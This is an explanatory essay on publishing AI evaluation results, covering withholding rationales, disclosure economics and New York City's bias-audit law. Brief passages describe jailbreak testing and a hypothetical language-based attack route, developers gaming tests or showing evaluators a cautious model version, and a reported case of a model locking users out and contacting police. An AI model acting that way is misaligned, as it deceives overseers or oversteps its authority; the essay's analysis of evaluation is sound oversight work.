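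It is less clear that the results have to be public, since a court could have ordered the vendor to give them to Gatlin's lawyer. But many people never learn that a system has assessed them, so they don't know to ask for evidence. If results are public, journalists and campaigners can look for harm on their behalf. Raman and colleagues add that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability when people have no means of redress.

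Testing can also harm the people it is meant to protect. IBM, for instance, built a more diverse face-recognition dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to be included. Raji and colleagues also object to proposals to treat audits like *Gender Shades* as proof that a product is fit for use. Software that labels everyone male or female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when its accuracy is high. They may prefer that nobody use it, but a good public score could make it easier to sell.

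### When publication helps

These cases suggest that publication is most likely to help when readers can compare the results, somebody acts on them, and companies can't easily raise their scores without improving their products.

Restaurant grades don't always help diners compare restaurants. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's 2012 study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten US jurisdictions, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. In New York, a restaurant's score was a poor guide to how clean it would be at later inspections. Diners could learn very little from either city's grades. To compare AI systems, evaluators have to use the same cases and settings as well as the same scale. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes one way to do this for software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches about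 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall, then compares the false match rates for different groups. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its false matches simply by choosing a stricter threshold, even though the software would then fail to recognise more people.

Civil rights groups and lawmakers can act on published results, as well as customers. After *Gender Shades*, civil rights groups cited the results in letters to companies, and a US senator cited them in letters to federal agencies. The audit also named several competitors, so each could see that its rivals might fix the problem first. A score buried in a long document about a single company's product would probably put much less pressure on that company.

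The hardest problem is stopping companies from raising scores without improving their products, because the obvious remedies conflict. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a system on them. Raji and Buolamwini had this protection, because nobody had given the companies the portraits before the second test. But outsiders need to see the questions to check the evaluation. Reusing questions makes it easy to follow changes, while new ones, like the photographs of cricketers, can show that an improvement was narrow.

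An evaluator could deal with much of this by keeping its current questions secret until it replaces them, then publishing the old ones. To keep the scores comparable, it could run both the old and new questions once at the switch, as OpenAI did with some of its alignment tests. Outsiders would have to wait to check the questions, but companies would have less opportunity to prepare for them.

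## Companies' reasons for withholding results

Many companies publish only some of their results, and only at launch. They and their defenders give several reasons for withholding the rest. The best way to judge a reason is to ask which part of an evaluation it protects: the test questions, the methods that testers used to attack the system, the transcripts of its answers, or the scores. A company can, for example, keep its test questions secret and still publish its scores.

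| Reason | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Attack methods and transcripts, and occasionally the score |
| Contamination and gaming | Test items |
| Trade secrets | Technical details of the system |
| Legal liability | The score and transcripts |
| Damage to reputation | The score |
| Misreading by the public | The score |
| Cost | No particular part |
| User privacy and customer contracts | Transcripts, and scores for tiny groups or named customers |
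| Disadvantage against silent rivals | The score |

Most reasons for withholding a score concern harm to the company. Some of these are fair, but they need more scrutiny than reasons that concern harm to other people, which mostly support withholding information other than the score.

### Help to attackers

Publishing a jailbreak that works could help someone misuse the system. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that even describing a system's guardrails could make them easier to bypass. Anthropic made a similar point about Claude Fable 5, saying that users can probe visible safeguards.

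Some test questions are dangerous in themselves. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, for example, may need detailed correct answers to grade against. The Canadian institute's post for the AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators keep such questions private and instead describe how they wrote and checked them, perhaps with some harmless examples written as illustrations.

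These are strong reasons to withhold attacks and dangerous questions, but they seldom justify withholding the attacks' success rate. An attacker who reads that 8.5% of a set of jailbreaks got past GPT-6 Astra still doesn't know which ones did.

Some people worry that publishing results would help other developers as well as criminals. Detailed results on what AI agents can do might attract investment and speed up the technology before anyone has made it safe. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post written at the request of the testing group ARC Evals (now METR), accepts this risk but favours publishing anyway. It argues that companies and governments take better precautions when they know what AI can do, and that people who already build AI learn the least from such results. The post's "wild guess" is that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as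 the harms. Its author had encouraged the group's work, so the estimate isn't neutral. When ARC Evals published its tests of GPT-4 and Claude soon afterwards, it left out the transcripts.

### Contamination and gaming

If test questions appear online, a developer may train a later model on them, by accident or on purpose. The Canadian institute recommends holding some questions back. Evaluators disagree about how many, but the institute thinks the share has to be large, because a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Hidden questions also help evaluators detect such training. If a chatbot scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on equally hard hidden ones, it was probably trained on the published ones.

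Contamination is a bigger concern for outside evaluators, because when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question put to the model. Bucknall and colleagues mention ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose organisers tried OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

Hiding a test's questions from the public stops rivals from training on them, which matters if the company that wrote the test wants to compare its product with theirs. It doesn't stop the company itself, which already has the questions. Publishing the score reveals none of the questions. A developer that can submit many versions and see a score for each could gradually tune its system to the test, but an evaluator can prevent that by limiting attempts.

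### A score that shows attackers where to look

The Canadian institute lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold: dangerous test data, insights from attacks, and questions that could leak into training data. Otherwise it wants evaluators to be as open as possible. Scores aren't on the list, but the institute also tells evaluators to consider what outsiders could infer from anything they share, and an attacker can sometimes learn a lot from a score.

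Suppose a developer tests its chatbot every week with 100 harmful requests in each of 12 languages. One week, the chatbot answers 40 of the requests in Welsh and 2 in each of the other 11 languages. Anyone who saw those figures could attack the system by writing in Welsh, even without seeing the test questions or transcripts.

By the institute's criteria, the Welsh score is an insight from an attack. The developer should give it to the people who can fix the fault, and possibly to trusted bodies, but not yet to the public. The developer would have to withhold all 12 scores, because omitting only the Welsh one would show readers where to look. It could publish the total of 62 harmful answers to 1,200 requests, or 5.2%. If the total had been 2% the week before, attackers would still learn that something had gone wrong, but they would have to find the fault themselves.

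The criteria don't settle how long the developer should wait, or how to weigh the danger from attackers against the interests of users. A school in Wales that relies on the chatbot needs to know about the fault. Secrecy may also offer little protection, since an attacker who tries a dozen languages could find the fault in an afternoon. The developer should therefore warn affected customers privately, and publish the full breakdown once it has fixed the fault or a set deadline has passed.

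The argument that publishing results helps attackers applies to few scores. If a shop's chatbot quoted more wrong prices in Welsh than in English, publishing the difference would not help an attacker, and Welsh-speaking shoppers would benefit immediately.

### Trade secrets

Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI gave "the competitive landscape" as a reason for leaving the model's architecture out of its 2023 report on GPT-4. They cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that copied such an improvement could save a lot of money. Companies have similar reasons to protect their training methods, data and the way their models use extra computing time on hard questions.

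A rival can't rebuild any of this from a score, but it may be able to work out part of a model's structure from the exact probabilities the model gives to possible next words. An evaluator who uses those probabilities may therefore have to keep them private. Energy use is a borderline case, because it could help a rival estimate how much computing a model needs. One non-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that some firms that rent out computers won't reveal even the zip code of a data centre, which makes it harder for their customers to calculate emissions.

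A company may also want to hide which version of a model it tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company could let evaluators test a cautious version and sell its customers a more useful one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary code, which identifies the model without describing it. A company can't plausibly claim that withholding such a code protects its technology.

### Legal liability

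A published result can become evidence in court. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot mishandled 5% of test conversations about self-harm, and a user later comes to harm. The family's lawyer could use the report to argue that the company knew about the danger. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research that names legal exposure as a barrier to openness about training data. Bucknall and colleagues think secrecy about this data can help companies defend themselves against copyright claims.

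Keeping test results secret gives a company limited protection, because a court may order it to hand over its records. Secrecy also leaves people using a product that the company knows is faulty. But a company that never ran the test would have no such records, so the law can end up punishing the company that looked for the problem.

Reuel and colleagues suggest that legal "safe harbors", which shield people from some penalties if they meet certain conditions, could reduce companies' fear of reporting. A safe harbor should protect companies that publish a bad score, but it should not excuse them from fixing the fault. Otherwise, a company could publish the 5% figure, change nothing and escape responsibility for the harm in June.

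### Reputation and misreading

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, its system card described tests in which users did something seriously wrong and the system prompt encouraged the model to take initiative. The model sometimes locked the users out of systems or emailed the press and the police. Anthropic called these actions "concerning extremes", but many news articles still vilified Claude in particular, and some readers thought the company had intended the behaviour.

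Anthropic could fairly complain if honest reporting made its model look worse than rivals' models that nobody had tested in the same way. But companies can prevent much of this misreading by publishing more about the test conditions and other models' results.

Withholding results doesn't prevent people from misreading a system's performance. The 2023 alarm that GPT-4 was getting worse began with outside researchers' scores, and regular results from OpenAI on the same tasks would have helped people check that claim.

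Protecting a company's reputation is a poor reason to withhold a score that is accurate and easy to understand. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice than its competitors, customers should think less of it.

### Cost, privacy and contracts

Publishing test results costs money beyond the testing itself, because staff have to check the results, remove private information, explain the method and get approval. One expert at NIST's workshops complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules for research on people. An employee of a for-profit company told Reuel and colleagues that designing new ways to evaluate social impact was "incredibly time consuming".

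Cost is a good reason for a small charity not to write a 200-page report, but a much weaker reason for a large developer that has already run a test not to add the latest score to a table. Explaining a method also takes much less work after the first report if the method stays the same. Templates can reduce the work further, and the Canadian institute points to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

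Privacy is a strong reason to withhold transcripts. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who explain that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. A score rarely identifies anyone, but it can when the group is tiny. If a hospital reported that its software had misdiagnosed one of the three patients with a rare disease on a ward, the patients' relatives might work out who it was. To reduce this risk, the hospital could combine several months of results or leave out groups below a stated size.

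Contracts with business customers can also limit what a company publishes. A vendor of hiring software, for example, may have promised not to name the employers that use it. Publishing only one impact ratio for all employers combined would keep that promise but could hide a disparity at one of them. The vendor could instead publish a separate ratio for each employer, labeled A, B and C. This would reveal the disparity and keep the employers anonymous, unless the vendor had so few customers that readers could guess who they were. New contracts could allow publication.

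### Rivals who stay silent

A company that publishes its results may be at a disadvantage if its competitors don't publish theirs. If two companies' chatbots each fail 5% of the same safety test and only one company reports it, customers may conclude that the other chatbot is safer. Experts at NIST's workshops said that there is little incentive to report incidents, and that some organisations have an incentive to hide "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information".

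Even companies with good scores may prefer that nobody publishes. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of economic research, describes a model in which two competitors disclose nothing because comparable scores would force them to compete harder on price. Publication can also reduce demand for a whole industry. According to the review, for example, no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful than others.

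This is a reasonable excuse for one company, but it also supports requiring every company to publish the same kinds of results at the same time. A company with no other reason for withholding its results should not object to that requirement.

### Publishing later

Delaying publication can deal with several of these problems. Publishing an old score does much less harm once the developer has fixed the weakness it revealed. Test questions become safe to publish once they are retired, and many trade secrets lose their value over time. Delay doesn't help much with privacy, because a conversation about someone's illness is still private a year later.

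Delayed publication also makes results less useful to readers. Reuel and colleagues found that 191 of the 1,493 evaluations that developers reported (13%) came out after the model's release. These later reports tended to be more thorough, but some were very late. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did, when many organisations had already chosen their models.

A delay that suits ordinary software may be too long for AI. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 only 75 days after the one for GPT-6 Astra. A 90-day delay would have kept some of Astra's first results private until after its successor arrived.

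Companies that delay publication should set the length of the delay before they know the result, because otherwise they can publish good scores immediately and hold bad ones until few people care. Delays can also serve commercial purposes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or reflect badly on its Gemini models.

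### Stated reasons and evidence of motive

A company can give a good reason for withholding results but act on a different one. Outsiders rarely see how it decided, so interviews with employees are some of the best evidence available, though still weak.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 about why companies report so little on topics such as bias and energy use. Five worked for for-profit companies, and the others worked for non-profits, universities or a civil society group. One for-profit employee said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same employee said that companies often evaluated topics such as bias only if doing so helped to sell the product, affected business metrics or was required. Another for-profit employee said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so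 companies reported nothing rather than make themselves look bad.

Interviewees also gave reasons unrelated to hiding bad news, including a shortage of staff and a lack of good methods. One said that evaluations helped a company decide how much risk to accept. Reuel and colleagues conclude that some gaps come from real difficulty and others from a choice to put the work aside. They point out that developers used to report environmental costs, so such reporting is evidently possible. Growing secrecy about computing power could also explain part of the decline in that reporting.

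All the interviewees were anonymous, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals. The interviewers showed them charts of the gaps before asking for explanations, and the interview guide gave legal risk and harm to reputation as examples of barriers. This may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews are good evidence that these motives exist in some companies, but they can't show how common the motives are.

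Outsiders can also check whether a company applies its stated reason to good results. A developer that is worried about attackers should withhold the details of a jailbreak test whether its model did well or badly. If it withholds them only in years when scores are low, security is probably not its main reason. Companies do publish some bad results, however. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in simulated conversations about self-harm.

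### Why silence might give a bad score away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies can't hide bad results for long, because buyers will assume the worst of a company that says nothing.

In a hypothetical market, five companies sell chatbots that score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the same test. Each company knows its own score. Buyers know the five scores but not which company has which, and they will pay more for a better chatbot.

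If nobody publishes, buyers treat every chatbot as average and value it at 70. The companies that scored 80 and 90 can therefore gain by publishing. The other three average 60, so the company that scored 70 publishes as well. The remaining two average 55, so the company that scored 60 also publishes. Only the company that scored 50 still withholds its result, and everybody can work out its score.

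Economists call this "unraveling". If it worked reliably, governments would not need to make companies publish. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* lists several conditions for unraveling, including disclosure that costs nothing, attentive buyers and a single agreed measure of quality. The AI market meets few of them.

### Why companies can often stay silent

The unraveling stops early if publishing is expensive. Suppose it costs each company the equivalent of 6 points. The companies with 70, 80 and 90 still publish, but the company with 60 stays silent, because buyers will then value it at 55, while publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 54.

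Inattentive buyers have a similar effect. Suppose publishing is free, but half the buyers assume that a silent company is average and value its chatbot at 70. The other half reason correctly and value it at 55. The average valuation is 62.5, so the company with 60 again has no reason to publish. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports this kind of mistake in an experiment where players with private information revealed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many of the players who had to guess the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A person who buys one chatbot subscription gets very little of that feedback.

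Buyers also can't rank companies that take different tests. A company that scores 60 on a common test may be able to write another on which it scores 90. If every company publishes only its best result, all the published scores will be high and buyers will learn almost nothing from them.

Committing to publish regularly is a further deterrent. According to the review, a company with a high score now may fear having to publish a lower one later. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because an unusually good score is often partly luck. A company that publishes weekly would also attract attention if it stopped after a bad week, which it could have avoided by never publishing.

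Finally, a company may publish no results because it never ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) describes his setting as one in which some sellers have information, others have none, and only part of the information reaches the market.

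Suppose the example also includes five companies whose chatbots have the same range of quality, from 50 to 90, but nobody has tested them. Buyers can't distinguish these companies from ones that are hiding a result. If the tested companies with 50 and 60 stay silent, they belong to a group of seven silent companies with an average quality of about 66. Both gain because buyers who expect that average will overestimate their quality.

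Buyers of AI often can't tell whether a company withheld a test result or never ran the test. For example, OpenAI had no sycophancy score to withhold before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because its release process didn't test for sycophancy. Companies could remove much of this doubt by publishing a dated list of every test they run, even if they withhold some of the scores.

### Whether compulsory publication discourages testing

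A law could require companies to publish their results. The most serious objection is that a company might then avoid running tests whose results it wouldn't want to publish. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) presents a model in which a seller avoids testing only if disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose a company's chatbot is equally likely to score 50 or 90, the company doesn't know which, and testing costs the equivalent of 5 points. If publication is optional, buyers expect the company to test because testing is cheap, so they take silence to mean that the chatbot scored 50. If publication is compulsory and the company obeys the law, silence can only mean that the company didn't test, so buyers value the chatbot at the average of 70.

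| | Average value if the company doesn't test | Average value if it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Publication is optional | 50 | (50 + 90)/2 − 5 = 65 |
| Publication is compulsory | 70 | (50 + 90)/2 − 5 = 65 |

The company tests its system when publishing the results is optional but not when it is compulsory, so a law requiring publication in order to inform buyers would leave them knowing less.

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, also found that companies learn less about risks when they have to disclose what they find. But Polinsky and Shavell think either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society, because under a mandatory rule buyers hear everything the companies do know. If companies are liable only when they have been negligent, mandatory disclosure still discourages testing. If they have to pay for all harm regardless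 of fault, they have no reason to hide a risk, and the two rules have the same effect.

These models do not measure what companies actually do, and they leave out an important reason to test. An AI company needs tests to build a product that works and to find faults before its customers do, so it is unlikely to stop checking whether its model can write code. It is more likely to drop tests that could embarrass it without helping it sell anything. The review gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. Evaluations of social impact are the kind of test that could disappear, since one interviewee said that companies often do them only for business reasons or because of regulation.

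Lawmakers could make the testing compulsory too. A company that published no results would then be breaking the law, and it couldn't benefit from buyers' uncertainty. The rule would have to specify what to measure, how often and with how many cases. Otherwise a company could comply while using too few cases to detect a small change.

Strict enforcement can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a company that may pay a fine if a regulator catches it hiding a result. Tougher enforcement reduced selective reporting, but it also made the company search for less information. A government could respond by requiring companies to run and publish a fixed set of tests, while giving them time to repair any fault they find through their own additional testing before they have to report it.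 Inspectors would need to check that companies didn't relabel a required test as an additional one after a bad result.

That extra testing is worth protecting because a regulator can require only tests that somebody has thought of. A list of required tests written in early 2025 could easily have omitted sycophancy.

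## New York City's annual published bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias every year and to post the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), this was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. It applies only to jobs located at a New York City office at least part of the time and to remote jobs attached to one. Companies that sell the software have no duties under the law.

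The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rule, it does so if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's opinion 40% and a written test 20%, the law appears not to apply, but it would if the employer moved one percentage point from the recruiter's opinion to the software score.

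For software that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For software that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The data should come from real use, and nobody may guess applicants' race or sex. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the software. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use "test data" from another source but must explain where it came from.

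The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the software, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law but doesn't approve auditors, according to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

Before using the software, the employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group. It must also post how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it uses such software. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. At one violation a day, an employer could owe at most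 about $547,500 a year.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's rule includes a hypothetical audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 25% of Asian women and 75% of Hispanic men score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that result and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, although it might break other laws against discrimination.

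### How many employers posted an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for audits and notices the way a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

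Even trained searchers often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were. Some employers had put the report in a page footer, and others among privacy notices and diversity statements. Two of the 18 reports turned up only after Consumer Reports emailed the employers.

### Why a missing report doesn't prove a violation

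An employer with no posted audit might not use hiring software, or might have decided that its software plays too small a part in its decisions for the law to apply. It might also be breaking the law, either because it has never heard of the requirement or because it is hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". A missing notice is just as hard to interpret, because employers can send notices by email or post and the students didn't submit applications.

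Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so the 5% of employers with a posted report is not a compliance rate. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used automated hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its software.

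This discretion was controversial from the start. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 comments that DCWP received on its final draft of the rule. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and DCWP kept it. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

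### Why nearly all the ratios were above 0.8

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine, or about 2%, were below the four-fifths threshold. (They also report that 96% were above it, which doesn't quite match.) Employers' discretion may partly explain why so few were below it. An employer that expects a bad ratio can legally avoid the audit by giving the software slightly less weight in its decisions. It could also break the law by getting an audit and hiding it while continuing to use the software.

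There is some evidence that employers hide audits. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the results. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8 for some group. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the software, and it didn't reply to the researchers. An employer might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fines, so selective posting is a plausible explanation, but we can't tell from the posted reports alone how common it is.

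*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection and found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the 2% than it seems to, because the 53% is a share of audits and the 2% is a share of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. The later study also covered another year and included audits that vendors had posted. So employers and vendors do publish some bad ratios, and one low figure in a table of 23 isn't necessarily unusual.

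### What the posted audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a posted audit.

Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the source of the rest was unclear. Some of the test data was worthless as evidence about hiring. In at least one case, the auditor used a program to generate random scores for invented applicants.

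Missing information about applicants was a much more common problem. In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits most applicants' was. The city's rule contains an example that can be used to see how much this matters. Software selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white ones, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. The audit leaves out another 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues would calculate the possible range for a group's selection rate as follows:

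selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

If all 250 applicants with missing data were Black, the true rate for Black applicants could be from 27% (170/640) to 66% (420/640). With the white rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27. It is very unlikely that all 250 belong to one group. But even if only 38 were Black, in line with Black applicants' share of the rest, the ratio would fall to 0.77 if the software rejected all 38.

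In the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. These figures are worst cases, not estimates of how many tools discriminate, but they mean that a published ratio just above 0.8 is weak evidence that the software passes the four-fifths test.

Pooled data makes it hard to learn about any particular employer. Audits of the vendor HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses. The rule may allow this, but readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. A good pooled ratio can hide a bad ratio at an individual employer, as the hypothetical example in the fairness section showed.

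For software that gives scores, the required comparison with the median can also miss disparities in who is selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. The rule doesn't require an auditor to calculate that figure.

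The annual audits may have satisfied the law, but they were also a poor record of change over time. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, and some new audits seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Without a version number, readers couldn't tell whether a different ratio meant that the software had changed.

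Readers could often learn from a published audit which firm had audited a tool and how the tool had treated applicants who gave their race and sex. That is more than most employers published before the law, but applicants can seldom tell from it whether a particular employer uses the software fairly. Some auditors and vendors claimed much more than their data could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

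### Auditors' and employers' objections

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but didn't think it worked well. Their most practical complaint was that the law puts the duty on the employer, while the vendor often holds the data and has no duty to hand it over. Some auditors also ran into non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors.

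Even with access, an auditor has a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. One said that, if acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others reported that people still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the ban. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half male and half female.

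The interviewees disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. Some thought that an auditor who also advises a client on fixing its software has a conflict of interest, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others said they could do a better audit by working closely with the client. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor, which the city's rule doesn't allow.

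These auditors sell services that a stricter law might make more valuable, which gives them a reason to criticize this one. But some admitted to weaknesses in their own trade, which makes their complaints about data more convincing. Several also credited the audits with prompting clients to think about how they use AI, and one called the law "the first pancake", meaning that a bad first attempt can make later ones better.

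Employers and vendors objected mainly that the law was too broad and burdensome. In a comment published with DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital system NYU Langone Health wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and needed software to process them. It feared that having to give ten business days' notice would prolong staff shortages. Under the city's later guidance, an employer can post one general notice on its website, wait ten business days once, and then use the software for every new job, which largely resolves this concern.

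Another commenter raised the better objection that people reading CVs are biased too, and that nobody can audit a recruiter's ten-second glance. Wright and colleagues agree that applicants can't make an informed choice without figures for the human alternative. An impact ratio of 0.85 may be worse or much better than the employer's recruiters would achieve. The sensible response is to measure the recruiters as well, since exempting the software from audits would leave applicants with even less information.

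### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the system "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 potential problems.

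Those 32 companies were on researchers' lists because they had published audits, so the comparison is good evidence that DCWP overlooked faults in posted reports, but it can't show how many employers failed to post one. The state's 17 findings were only potential violations, and DCWP might have rejected some or all of them after a full investigation.

DCWP relied mostly on complaints, which were hard to make. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and produced the apparent duplicates for HireVue's tools. Applicants also can't complain about software they don't know an employer has used, so a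 lack of complaints is very weak evidence that employers are obeying the law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints, train staff, check that audits are annual, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had found.

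The rule doesn't appear to have changed since. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still linked to the 2023 rule and listed no amendments. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency has become more aggressive overall under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. That could lead to more checks on hiring software, but the agency may have other priorities.

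### Four failures and their remedies

The law's problems with publication, scope, measurement and enforcement need different remedies. Gerchick and colleagues propose most of the remedies below, and Wright and colleagues propose the change in scope.

| Failure | Proposed remedy | What the remedy would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Put every audit in one public register and keep the old ones | Employers that say they are exempt would still be missing |
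| Scope | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight it gets | More employers would post audits with the same weak measurements |
| Measurement | Use the employer's real cut-off, and show how far missing data could change the ratios | Employers could still hide a bad result |
| Enforcement | Require employers to register an audit before using the tool, and fine those that don't | An audit could follow the rules and still reveal little |

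A public register is probably the easiest of these to introduce, and it would save applicants from searching through page footers. But the city should change the law's scope first, because until then nobody could tell from the register whether a missing employer had broken the law or had just given its software slightly less weight.

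## Showing results to regulators and chosen evaluators instead of the public

New York City's law makes bias audits public, but few job applicants have the data or skill to check one. A middle position is to give the full results to someone who can check them, such as a regulator or outside evaluator, and a summary to everyone else.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for this approach. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions about risk.

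### What the public has to take on trust

This arrangement deals with most of the good reasons for secrecy. The developer whose chatbot failed in Welsh could show a regulator the scores for all 12 languages and publish only the total. Unlike someone reading a published table, the regulator could also read private transcripts and look for tests that the company ran but left out of its report.

Readers of the summary have to trust that the evaluator saw the right records, understood them and was free to report bad news. They also have to trust the summary's wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too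 high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-5, read the private version and calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but a reader could easily have assumed a factor of 1.3.

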